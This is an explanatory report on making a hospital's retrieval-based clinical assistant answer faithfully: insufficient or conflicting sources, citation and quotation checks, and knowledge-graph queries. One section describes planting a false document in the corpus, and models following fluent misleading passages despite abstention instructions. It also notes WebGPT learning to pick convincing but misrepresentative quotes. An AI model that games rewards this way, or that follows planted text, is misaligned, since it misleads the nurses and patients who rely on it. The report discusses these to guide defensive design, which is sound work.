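The sources may also answer only part of a question. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, wrote questions with three parts and supplied material that covered one, two or all of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts that the material didn't cover. When Mohammadi added one sentence telling the model to answer only from the material and to say when something wasn't covered, the rate fell to zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, it fell from 90% to 6%.

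The instruction didn't stop the models from overstating what the material did contain. For example, "most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". A stricter judge model found unsupported additions in 17% of the covered parts for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 19% for Llama. This was a pilot with 30 cases, all by one person, but the instruction is easy to add. The hospital should also log the questions the assistant declines, so that the people responsible for the documents can see what is missing.

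Sometimes a guideline deliberately makes no recommendation. Epstein included five immunisation questions where this was the case, and models without documents gave a firm instruction in 82% of their answers. If the hospital has no rule on something nurses often ask about, its protocol should state that there is no rule, so that the search can find that statement.

### When the passages are related but insufficient

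Search engines rank passages by relevance, but a relevant passage may not answer the question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of someone asking which laboratory had the room 404 that the "Page Not Found" error was named after. A passage explaining that a 404 error means the server can't find a page is relevant, but it doesn't name a laboratory.

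Joren and colleagues call the text supplied with a question its context, and they call a context sufficient if it contains all the information needed to give a definitive answer. As with support, the answer doesn't have to be true. Text that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient. Unlike a test of support, this test doesn't need an answer, so a system can apply it before the model writes anything.

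People labelled 115 difficult questions and their contexts, and Joren and colleagues then recorded what several models did with them:

| Model | Wrong, sufficient context | Wrong, insufficient context | Declined, insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

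Every model answered wrongly more often when the context was insufficient, though only slightly more often for GPT-4o. The models declined at least half of the questions with insufficient context, but ideally they would have declined nearly all.

Retrieval can make models less likely to decline to answer. In a larger test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions when it had no documents and 52% when it had them. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions without documents and to 66.1% when the documents were insufficient. This comparison probably overstates the effect, because the 66.1% covers only the questions for which the documents fell short, and these may be harder than the whole set used for the 10.2%.

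On the larger question sets, the leading models also correctly answered between 35% and 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and many came from what the models had learned in training. The nurse couldn't confirm any of them from the passages, so the hospital shouldn't count them as successes.

Small models still answered questions without enough evidence in 2026. Chen and colleagues told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer, but the models answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of such questions, depending on the model. Some also refused questions they could have answered, including one that refused 29.7% of them.

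Chen and colleagues therefore check the evidence before the model writes. Their program, RINSE, adds up three scores, one for each way that evidence can fall short:

- whether the passages cover every part of the question
- whether any passage offers an answer at all
- whether a small language model that reads the passages together considers them sufficient

RINSE ranked the sufficient version of a case above the insufficient one 83.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A leading commercial model scored 78.4% on the same evidence. RINSE takes about 37 milliseconds per question, so a hospital could run it on every question. But it scored only 68.4% on its hardest dataset, so the hospital should first test it on its own questions. When RINSE judges the evidence insufficient, the assistant can search again, retrieve more text or decline to answer. Joren and colleagues used a similar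 check together with the model's own confidence to decide when to decline. Among the questions the model did answer, this raised the share of correct answers by 2–10%.

### Outdated rules and rules from elsewhere

The document's date and issuing body may be the only signs that a cited rule is outdated or foreign, so the assistant should show both beside the link.

Giving a model the right rule usually fixes the error. All 28 models failed Epstein's question about a recently changed vaccine recommendation for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults, and 25 gave the old rule. When given the current clause, all 28 answered correctly. On a question about ear infections in Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children, eight models gave a dose from another country's guidance. When given the Australian guideline, 27 of the 28 answered correctly. Live web search also helped, raising the scores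 of all ten models Epstein tested with it to between 84% and 95%, even though Epstein had designed some questions so that the easiest page to find was outdated or foreign.

Models do less well when they have to combine an old rule with its revision. For *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 changes to clinical recommendations. They gave 14 models the old recommendation and the text of the updated guideline, then asked for the current advice. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the changes, but only 77.9% of its answers included everything that had changed. The rest might, for example, omit a condition or state a recommendation too strongly.

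Some of these omissions are harmless, and an automated judge rated 91.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers clinically correct. But when two clinicians reviewed answers from Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, they judged 61 of the 144 incomplete ones clinically wrong. Telling Qwen3-4B to prioritize the revised text made it keep outdated content less often (4.3% of the time, down from 5.9%) but hardly changed the share of complete answers.

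Zeng and colleagues didn't test the new guideline alone, so their results don't show how much the old text contributed to the errors. Removing the old text is still safer, since a model can't copy a rule it never receives. The hospital should keep old versions for its records in an archive that the assistant doesn't search. Ordinary code can also exclude documents from other countries before the search begins.

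### When sources disagree

Two current documents can also conflict. Suppose a national guideline allows two weeks for the kidney test and the hospital's own protocol allows only one. The assistant might give different answers on different days, each with a citation that supports it. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) quotes an outside estimate that about 25% of the contexts retrieved from the web contain conflicting information. Documents the hospital has chosen itself should conflict far less often, but some will.

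The model handles these conflicts poorly. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, cites earlier findings that models favor whichever passage agrees with what they learned in training. When a guideline has just changed, that may well be the wrong passage. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested how assistants handle conflicting records about a user. Models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were better at noticing a conflict than at acting on it, and often described the conflict without expressing suitable uncertainty or asking the question that would have resolved it.

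Someone at the hospital should decide in advance which documents take priority and record the ranking with the documents. Ordinary code can then apply it. If two documents have equal rank, the assistant should show both passages with their dates and tell the nurse whom to ask.

### When memory and document disagree

A model may also ignore the document and answer from memory. Wu and colleagues tested six models on 1,294 questions, 249 of them about drug doses, using documents that contained either the correct answer or a false one. When only the document was right, GPT-4o and Claude Opus kept their own wrong answer about 4% of the time. They made the opposite error much more often. When only the model's memory was right, GPT-4o adopted the document's false answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%.

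The models were less likely to use a document's number when it was far from the answer they gave without a document. Without one, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. The correct answer in the test was 30 mg. GPT-4o changed its answer to 30 mg when given the true document and to 45 mg when given a false one, but it answered 20 mg when a document gave 300 mg. A model may therefore ignore an absurd misprint in a protocol, but it will probably repeat a plausible one.

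Newer models follow documents even more readily, at least in simple tests. Jeripity Venkata placed one false sentence before each of 450 questions, mostly about films, books and similar subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the models had already answered the question, Claude followed the sentence only 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. The models were least likely to follow false sentences that contradicted well-known facts. The assistant should retrieve its passages before the model answers, because a model that has already answered is harder to correct.

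The wording of the instruction has a larger effect. When Jeripity Venkata told five models to answer only from the document, they followed the document nearly every time. They followed it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge.

Clinical guidance that a model learned in training may be harder to override than facts about films. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents are least likely to alter a model's answer about facts that change over time or that people dispute. The hospital should therefore test the assistant on rules that have changed recently. If an answer gives the old interval but cites the new protocol, checking it against the protocol will reveal the error.

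Some methods make a model give more weight to the documents it is given. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) retested several of them and found that the best choice depends on how many documents are wrong. One of them, AdaCAD, had the second-highest score on true documents but scored 12 points below an ordinary model on false ones. In that test, 89% of the documents were false, which favors models that ignore them. A hospital that maintains its corpus well should have very few false documents, so it should usually want the model to follow what the documents say.

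### When someone plants a false document

A model that reliably follows the corpus will also follow a false document that someone has planted in it. Telling the model to abstain when unsure offers little protection. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* describes tests of three small models given this instruction. When the documents lacked the answer, the models answered at most 3% of the questions. When a fluent passage supported a wrong answer, they answered between 13.6% and 74.3%, depending on the model, the questions and the wording of the instruction.

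The nurse's check fails here too, because the cited passage supports the claim. She might notice that the answer contradicts her training or another document, but the hospital shouldn't count on it. The hospital should limit who can add or change documents, have a second person approve each change, and log every change so that staff can undo it. A program can regularly compare each national guideline in the corpus with the copy on its publisher's website. The hospital's own protocols have no outside copy, so the person responsible for each one should keep an approved version where the assistant's software can't alter it.

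## Making the model cite and quote its sources

Once the search has found the right passages, the assistant has to show the nurse which passage supports each statement. It can attach sources to a finished answer, cite them as it writes, or choose its evidence before writing. The method affects how much of the answer she can check and how long that takes. But even models that copy their sources word for word often leave out part of the evidence.

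### Citing afterwards or while writing

A system can add citations after writing the whole answer, by searching for passages that support each sentence. It can also cite while writing, producing each sentence and a marker such as "[2]" in one pass, in which case it picks each source before writing the rest of the answer.

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the two approaches on four datasets, mostly using the same small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. In the results they highlight, coverage is the share of the expected citations that appear in the answer, and correctness combines citation precision and recall:

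| Dataset | Coverage, citing afterwards | Coverage, citing while writing | Correctness, citing afterwards | Correctness, citing while writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 75% | 37% | 42% | 21% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 78% | 65% | 12% | 12% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 99% | 97% | 26% | 27% |
| FEVER (claims to verify) | 74% | 27% | 75% | 94% |

Citing after writing had higher coverage on every dataset, but citing during writing was more often correct on FEVER. The FEVER figures are hard to interpret because the paper defines coverage and recall in nearly the same words. If the two were the same, a coverage of 27% would limit correctness to 43%.

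Two people who checked samples of the answers also favoured citing afterwards, finding every claim properly supported in 78% of those answers, compared with 69% for citing while writing. With both approaches, answers often cited sources that were invented or not in the dataset (37% and 41% of answers). Retrieval made a bigger difference than the timing of citations, raising the correctness of citing while writing from 27% to 77% on FEVER.

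Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the model writes its answer for high-stakes uses. Their evidence is modest, since the methods they compared differed in more than timing and a larger model might be better at citing as it writes. One also can't tell from these scores when a model wrote from what it learned in training and the program then found a guideline that happened to agree.

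*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey, found that 58% of approaches using outside evidence retrieved it before writing, while 18% looked for it only afterward. A builder can combine the two by retrieving passages first, letting the model write from them, and adding the citations at the end.

### Choosing the evidence first

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI built an early system that chose its evidence before writing. They trained GPT-3 to operate a text-only web browser with typed commands for searching, following links, scrolling and quoting. When the model issued the quote command, the program looked for the quoted text on the current page and saved the text only if it was there. After browsing, the model wrote its answer from the question and the saved quotes.

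The system therefore worked in this order:

P(evidence, answer | question) = P(evidence | question) × P(answer | question, evidence)

The first factor is the probability of collecting those quotes, and the second is the probability of writing that answer after seeing them. The model could still add something from memory or misread a quote. Nakano and colleagues report that the model's remaining errors were usually mistakes in paraphrasing or combining information.

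People preferred the best version's answers to those of human demonstrators using the same browser 56% of the time. But the training also rewarded the model for picking quotes that people would find convincing, even if they misrepresented the evidence as a whole. Asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, WebGPT relied on an unreliable source and answered that the power of thought can make wishes come true. A hospital can keep such pages out of its corpus, but its assistant could still quote a guideline that supports the question's assumption and leave out one that doesn't.

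*Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) describes a system that picks short pieces of the source text and then writes from them. Each sentence cites the pieces used to write it, so the system doesn't have to search for support afterwards. These short citations nearly halved the time people needed to check facts, with little effect on accuracy.

For the nurse with an 80-year-old patient, such a system should pick both the two-week rule and the exception for patients over 75. If it misses the exception, the answer probably will too. The pharmacists who list the points a safe answer needs can also mark the sentences that state them, so the hospital can separately test how well the system picks sentences.

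### Checking quotes word for word

A link to a 60-page guideline still leaves the nurse with a lot to read. A verbatim quote check gives her the relevant words directly:

1. The model writes a claim, copies a supporting passage and names the section it came from.
2. An ordinary program looks for the passage in that section.
3. If the program finds it, the nurse sees the claim and the passage together. If not, the system asks the model to try again or removes the claim.

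*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) introduced GopherCite, a DeepMind system that wrote an answer, then the title of a web page and a quote from that page, all as one string of text. After brief training, the model copied passages perfectly about 75% of the time. To make every quote exact, the system could block any next token that didn't continue a passage in the source.

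This constraint guaranteed that quotes were exact, but not that they were relevant. Before training the model to cite, the researchers gave it a few examples, applied the constraint, and tested it on questions that needed an explanation. People judged only 20.7% of its answers to be both plausible and supported by their quotes. The finished system, which wrote 16 answers to each question and chose the one a second model rated highest, reached 66.9%.

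A quote can also support a false claim. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. On a set of questions designed to invite common misconceptions, people rated 59.3% of one version's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% true and informative. Menick and colleagues also note that some true claims, such as "no American president was ever an AI researcher", have no short supporting quote. The nurse would have the same difficulty with "none of our protocols mention this remedy", because no single passage could show that.

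The program also needs a rule for how closely a quote must match its source. Zhang and colleagues accept differences in capital letters, spacing, dashes and similar formatting, as well as an ellipsis if the pieces on either side appear in the section in the same order. Accepting ellipses could let through a seriously misleading quote. A model could shorten the two sentences of the hospital's invented guideline to "Repeat the kidney function test ... within one week", which passes the check but applies the exception for patients over 75 to everyone. Models rarely used ellipses in the study, so the hospital could reject them without losing many quotes.

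Rejecting every imperfect quote can cost more. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, tested two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B. When a program forced the models to copy the source exactly, they sometimes failed to produce a valid answer even after three more attempts. On one dataset, these failures affected around 40% of the questions. The researchers therefore also tried repairing quotes. Their program compares the model's quote with passages in the cited document:

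similarity = words in both ÷ words in either

If the most similar passage scores at least 0.7, the program replaces the model's quotation with that passage's exact words. For example, the model might misquote the exception as "In patients over 65, repeat it within one week." This and the true sentence share eight of their ten distinct words, so the similarity is 0.8 and the program shows the nurse the guideline's own sentence, with "over 75". But if the model has also written "over 65" in its claim, the claim is still wrong, so after every repair the system should check again whether the quotation supports the claim.

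Repair helped in some cases and not others. On general questions, it raised Qwen's score for finding the right passage from 12.8 to 61.9 out of 100. On biomedical questions, Gemma's score fell from 28.8 to 20.9. The models usually found the right document more easily than the right passage within it. They also favoured documents near the top of the list, with 81.8% of citations in the biomedical test going to the first two of five documents. A builder can test for this bias by reordering the documents and checking whether the citations change.

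### Interfaces that return exact positions

The model can indicate where a passage is and have a program extract the words, so it doesn't have to copy them itself. Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, describes an interface that does this. For plain text, the interface returns the document's number, the cited words, and their start and end character positions. Because the program extracts the words from the supplied document, the model can't misquote them. The customer also doesn't pay for the cited words as model output.

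Character positions can help the nurse see the text around a cited sentence. In the invented guideline, the two-week rule runs from character 0 to 70 and the exception from 71 to 118. If the assistant cites only the rule, ordinary code can highlight it and display the whole paragraph, so the nurse would see the exception too. The positions apply only to the version of the document that the model received, which is another reason to keep old versions.

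A citation that points to a valid position in the source may still not support the claim, and some claims may have no citation. In an example that asks the model for a list of named values, Anthropic tells developers to check that each value has at least one citation, because the interface doesn't ensure this. In Anthropic's launch announcement for the feature, a customer, Endex, reported that invented sources and formatting problems fell from 10% to zero. This is useful evidence about broken references, but it doesn't show whether the working ones supported the text.

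### Training a model to cite

Developers can also train models to cite better. GopherCite's developers collected 33,242 comparisons in which people read two answers with their quotes and chose the better one. They trained a reward model to predict these choices, then used its scores to train GopherCite and to choose among its answers. On short factual questions, choosing the highest-scoring of 64 answers instead of taking the first raised the share that were plausible and supported from 50.4% to 80.0%. When the system declined to answer the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, more than 90% of the remaining answers were plausible and supported.

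Newer methods reward specific parts of the task. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) concerns research agents, which search repeatedly to answer complicated questions. If developers reward only the final answer, an agent can learn to guess or take shortcuts. The method therefore breaks each question into smaller facts and rewards the agent for establishing each one, citing a correct source for it, and linking the facts to the answer. Agents trained this way did better on several benchmarks than agents rewarded only for correct answers.

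A model learns whatever its reward measures, so the definition of support matters here too. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses this reward for citations:

reward = 0.6 × citation quality + 0.4 × correct structure

If both parts run from 0 to 1, an answer with perfectly structured citations that support nothing still scores 0.4. The judge model is also told to count a statement as fully supported if the source supports "most information" in it. For the nurse, the unsupported information might be the age limit. A hospital that trains its own model should give a full score only if the source supports every detail.

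Another approach changes how the model represents a citation. An ordinary model treats "[2]" as a generic symbol that could refer to any document. *C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the symbol's usual vector with the average of the vectors for all the tokens in document 2. As the model writes, a small classifier predicts whether a citation should come next. If so, the model cites the document whose vector best matches the model's current activation. Across the three ALCE datasets, this improved citation quality by an average of 5.8% and answer correctness by 17.4%, compared with the best earlier method. But averaging a document's token vectors mainly captures its subject, so the method may not distinguish two versions of the same protocol.

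### How well 14 models quoted clinical guidelines

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a detailed test of verbatim quotation in medicine, using the system they had built on four American guidelines. They tested it with three questions on each of 74 guideline sections, 222 in total. Of the three, one asked for a fact, one described a patient, and one asked how to discuss treatment with a patient.

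DeepSeek V4 Flash chose the relevant sections once for each question, and all 14 models received the same sections. The instructions asked for two or three short sentences, with a short verbatim quote after each claim. The researchers then put every sentence that made a clinical claim through three tests:

- **Coverage:** does the claim have a citation?
- **Exact quotation:** does at least one of its quotes appear in the cited section?
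- **Full support:** do the quotes that passed, on their own, support every point in the claim?

Ordinary code performed the first two tests. DeepSeek V4 Flash judged support, seeing only the question, the claim and the quotes. All the percentages below are shares of each model's claims. The last column adds claims for which a second search of the same sections found the missing evidence:

| Model | Has a citation | Has an exact quote | Fully supported | After a second search |
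|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5% | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100.0% | 99.8% | 66.8% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 100.0% | 96.5% | 60.3% | 92.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.5% | 97.9% | 59.2% | 91.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
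| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.0% | 94.5% | 36.4% | 86.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 92.1% | 90.2% | 36.3% | 81.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 66.1% | 55.2% | 21.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6% | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Eleven of the models gave an exact quote for at least 90% of their claims. A hospital that tested only for exact quotes would rate Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 almost equal, though GPT-5.4 fully supported about twice as many of its claims.

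The three models at the bottom often failed before the support test, partly because they didn't follow the required format. GPT-4.1 mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, where the program counted them only for the last claim. When the researchers let citations count for up to five preceding claims, its coverage rose from 49.6% to 86.3%, though a reader would still have to work out which quote belonged to which claim.

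### What partial support looks like

In one answer, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant woman should be counselled about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, starting from 12 weeks, to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The quote from the guideline gave the dose and the purpose but didn't mention 12 weeks, so the judge rated the claim partially supported. A nurse could confirm the dose from the quote, but not when to start.

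Of the 645 Opus 5 claims that had an exact quote, the judge rated 244 fully supported, 399 partially supported and two unsupported. It found no quote that contradicted its claim. The 401 claims without full support fell short in these ways:

- 347 added something that the quotes didn't mention, such as a dose or a starting time.
- 40 made the guideline sound stronger, for example by turning "may consider" into "should".
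- 9 applied a recommendation to more people than the quote did.
- 5 turned an association into a cause.

An addition may well be correct, and the second search often found it elsewhere in the guideline. In the other errors, the assistant can misstate the guideline even when it quotes it exactly. If the assistant turned "consider stopping drug A" into "stop drug A", the nurse would notice only by comparing the wording carefully.

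Longer sentences contain more points to support, and Opus 5 wrote long ones. Over half of its quoted claims had at least 35 words, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. But Opus 5 also did worse on claims of similar length. Its quotes fully supported 59.3% of its quoted claims under 25 words, compared with 81.0% for GPT-5.4. With GPT-5.4's mix of short and long claims, Opus 5 would have fully supported about 45% of its quoted claims instead of 37.8%, still far below GPT-5.4's 76.9%.

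The instructions explain some of the rest. They asked for a "SHORT" quote, and Opus 5 may have followed this too literally. When the researchers asked instead for a passage supporting every point in the claim, Opus 5 fully supported 54.0% of its claims, GPT-5.4 88.2% and GPT-5 mini 88.6%. Across all the models, quotes became about 27% longer. With the original instructions, Opus 5 scored 37.1% in the first run but 43.4% and 43.2% in two repeats, so comparing with the first run alone probably overstates its gain. Compared with the average of the three runs, the new wording added about 13 percentage points.

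### How far to trust these figures

The study's questions probably make the task easier than it would be on a ward. GPT-4o mini wrote each one from a guideline section, so the guidelines nearly always contained an answer. Nurses leave out details, use local abbreviations and ask about things that no guideline covers. Two clinical professionals reviewed an earlier set of 135 questions written in the same way. One approved them all, and the other suggested changes to the wording of five. So the questions were reasonable, but they may not resemble what nurses ask.

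The support figures also depend on the judge model. Two of the researchers labelled 70 claims without seeing its verdicts, and agreed with it on 91% and 89% of them. Both accepted all 30 claims it had called fully supported. Of the 30 it had called partially supported, one researcher considered four fully supported and the other five. The judge may therefore be slightly too strict, and the true rates of full support somewhat higher.

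The scores changed with other judge models, but the gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 stayed similar. Among claims with an exact quote, Grok 4.3 rated 29.6% of Opus 5's claims and 64.1% of GPT-5.4's as fully supported. With GPT-5 mini as judge, the figures were 38.9% and 76.3%. The gap is therefore more certain than either model's exact score.

The study also relied only on instructions to make the Claude models copy passages, without using Anthropic's citation interface, so it doesn't show how well Claude chooses evidence through that interface. The study didn't measure whether the answers were clinically correct, complete or safe.

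### Finding the missing evidence

The second search by Zhang and colleagues covered claims that were only partially supported because they went beyond their evidence. For each claim, DeepSeek V4 Flash searched all the sections the original model had read for passages supporting the whole claim. Ordinary code then checked that the passages existed. For Opus 5, this search found evidence for 316 of 345 claims, raising the share of fully supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%.

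The increase suggests that the model could have supplied most of the missing evidence but quoted too little. The 85.1% is less reliable than the 37.1%, because the code checked only that the new passages were exact quotes, and no separate judge confirmed that they supported the claims. The model doing the search had also been told what to find, so it might have accepted passages that only came close.

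This makes a second search an obvious thing for a builder to try before paying for a better model or a larger corpus. Suppose the assistant tells the nurse, "Because your patient is 80, repeat the kidney function test within one week of the dose increase," and quotes only "In patients over 75, repeat it within one week." The quote supports the age limit and the interval, but not the kidney function test or the dose increase. A second search can add the sentence before it, and together the two sentences support the whole claim.

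The hospital could build the search into its assistant like this:

1. The model makes one point per sentence where it can, keeping a rule together with its exceptions, and quotes evidence for every point.
2. Ordinary code checks each quote against the exact version of the document that the model read.
3. A judge model looks for details in each claim that the quotes don't support. If it finds any, another model searches the same sections for them.
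4. Ordinary code checks the new quotes, and a judge that took no part in the search decides whether all the quotes together support the claim.
5. If a detail still has no support, the assistant marks it as unconfirmed and shows the whole section.

The judge's instructions in step 3 should distinguish sources that support a claim from those that are only relevant to it. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) does this for legal citations. Following its prompt, a model checks that any quoted words appear on the cited page, and then that the page supports the specific claim and doesn't just discuss the same area of law. Ordinary code can do the first check more reliably and with less compute, so the model only needs to judge support.

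Marking a detail as unconfirmed is safer than deleting it. In the aspirin example, deleting "starting from 12 weeks" would leave a claim that the quote fully supports, but the nurse would lose the starting time, which may well be correct. If the assistant marks the time as unconfirmed instead, she knows to look it up.

The extra search takes time and computing power. For each question, Opus 5 produced about 1.6 claims that needed an extra search. Longer quotes also give the nurse more to read. The assistant could show one sentence of evidence at first and let her open the rest, but it should always show exceptions and warnings in full.

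## Answering from a knowledge graph

A nurse who gets an exact quote still has to find the number in it, whereas a knowledge graph can return just the number and its source. Developers use knowledge graphs in two main ways. In one, a model turns the question into a formal query and a database runs it. In the other, often called GraphRAG, a model extracts a graph from documents, and the system uses the graph to find material for the answer.

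### Six facts and a query

Graphs come in two common formats, and *Graph Query Generation with Constraint-guided Large Language Agents* (2026) notes that most tools handle only one. In RDF, every fact is a three-part statement, such as "drug A requires kidney function test", and the query language is SPARQL. In a property graph, a relation can also carry details such as an age limit, and the usual query language is Cypher.

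Suppose the hospital stores these six invented facts in a property graph:

| Fact | Relation | Details | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | drug A requires kidney function test | after a dose increase, within 14 days | section 4.2, first sentence |
| 2 | drug A requires kidney function test | after a dose increase, within 7 days, patients over 75 | section 4.2, second sentence |
| 3 | drug A requires kidney function test | after starting treatment, within 28 days | section 4.1 |
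| 4 | drug A requires potassium test | after a dose increase, within 28 days | section 4.3 |
| 5 | drug A has maximum daily dose 20 mg | moderate kidney impairment | section 5.1 |
| 6 | drug A must not be combined with drug B | all patients | section 6.1 |

The nurse asks when to repeat the kidney test, now that the doctor has raised her 80-year-old patient's dose. The model translates this into Cypher:

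```
MATCH (:Drug {name: "drug A"})-[r:REQUIRES]->(:Test {name: "kidney function test"})
WHERE r.event = "dose increase"
RETURN r.within_days, r.over_age, r.source
```

The first line finds every "requires" relation between drug A and the kidney function test, which matches facts 1 to 3. The second keeps only those that apply after a dose increase. The third lists the details to return:

| within_days | over_age | source |
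|---|---|---|
| 14 | none | section 4.2, first sentence |
| 7 | 75 | section 4.2, second sentence |

Ordinary code then compares 80 with 75 and displays "Repeat the kidney function test within 7 days", along with both sentences from the guideline. The model wrote only the query, so it could not have misquoted the interval.

The source column records each fact's provenance, or where it came from, so a pharmacist can check every fact against its source sentence once, before any nurse relies on it. With text retrieval, the model writes new claims each time, and someone has to check them. Even with a knowledge graph, though, the pharmacist can't check in advance whether a future query will match what the nurse meant.

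### A valid query for the wrong question

Suppose the nurse types, "My patient started the higher dose of drug A today. When is the kidney test due?" Because of the word "started", the model writes `r.event = "start of treatment"`. The query is valid, and the database returns fact 3. The assistant answers "within 28 days" and cites section 4.1. The fact is correct and section 4.1 supports it, but an 80-year-old could have the test three weeks late.

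A nurse who sees only "28 days, section 4.1" has little reason to doubt it. So the assistant should also show how it interpreted her question, for example "Kidney function test after starting drug A", and let her correct it. The system in *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) lets users amend a query up to twice. A judge model could also catch the error if the claim it receives mentions the dose increase.

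An empty result can be just as misleading. Suppose the nurse asks whether her patient can take drug A with drug C, and the database has no relation between them. A poorly designed program might report this as "no interaction", but perhaps nobody has entered that pair. Reading a missing fact as false is called the closed-world assumption. It is reasonable for a complete train timetable, where a train that isn't listed doesn't run, but dangerous for a list of drug interactions that may be incomplete. The assistant should report that the database has no entry for the pair. If pharmacists have looked for an interaction and found none, they should record that as a fact with its own source and date.

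The query may also return nothing because it uses the wrong name. In a medical experiment reported in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026), the model at first invented entity names, and none of its queries returned anything. After the researchers added some example queries and a vector search for the graph's own names, 82% of queries returned rows. But a search for the nearest name can pick the wrong one, such as the slow-release version of a drug, so the nurse should see which entry the program matched.

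### Asking a company's database through a graph

Many organisations keep their facts in tables, which programs query in a language called SQL. Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023), in *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*, tested whether a graph makes such data easier for a model to query. They wrote 43 questions about an insurance company's claims and policies, and had GPT-4 answer each one repeatedly over about three weeks. In one version, GPT-4 received the definitions of 13 tables and wrote queries in SQL. In the other, it received an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of entities in a graph and the relations between them, and wrote queries in SPARQL. An answer counted as correct if the query returned the same data as an expert's.

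| Questions | Correct with SQL | Correct with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| All 43 | 16.7% | 54.2% |
| Simple, up to four tables | 25.5% | 71.1% |
| Calculations, up to four tables | 37.4% | 66.9% |
| Simple, five or more tables | 0% | 35.7% |
| Calculations, five or more tables | 0% | 38.5% |

GPT-4 never answered 27 of the questions correctly when it used SQL, compared with five when it used the graph. Its SQL queries often contained columns or values that didn't exist. Its SPARQL queries more often took a wrong path between two entities or used a relation backwards.

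Both versions used the same data, because the software translated each SPARQL query into SQL and ran it on the original tables. So the improvement must have come from the ontology, which described the business more clearly than the table definitions did. A good written description of the tables might have helped too, but the researchers didn't test one. They work for data.world, which sells knowledge graph software. Each table held only a few rows, so a wrong query could occasionally return the right answer by luck.

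### Checking the query before trusting it

In a follow-up, *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering*, Allemang and Sequeda (2024) also used the ontology to check queries. Asked for all the policies that an agent had sold, a model might put the agent first in the relation "sold by agent", as if a policy had sold the agent. The ontology requires this relation to start from a policy. A program can detect the mismatch without a language model and describe it in a sentence. GPT-4 then rewrote the query, and if it still failed after three attempts, the system answered "unknown".

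On the same insurance questions, 72.6% of the answers were now correct, 8% were "unknown" and 19.4% were wrong. About 30% of the repairs dealt with queries that returned internal identifiers instead of readable names, so some of the improvement was in presentation.

The method did much worse on another graph. Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, tested such checks on seven newer models' answers about UniProt, a large protein database. The six rules that compare a query with the ontology flagged 34.8% of the wrong answers, but also 22.1% of the correct ones. The researchers' own checks, based on UniProt's published ontology, flagged 18.9% of wrong answers and 16.8% of correct ones. Since most answers were correct, more than four in five of these warnings were false alarms.

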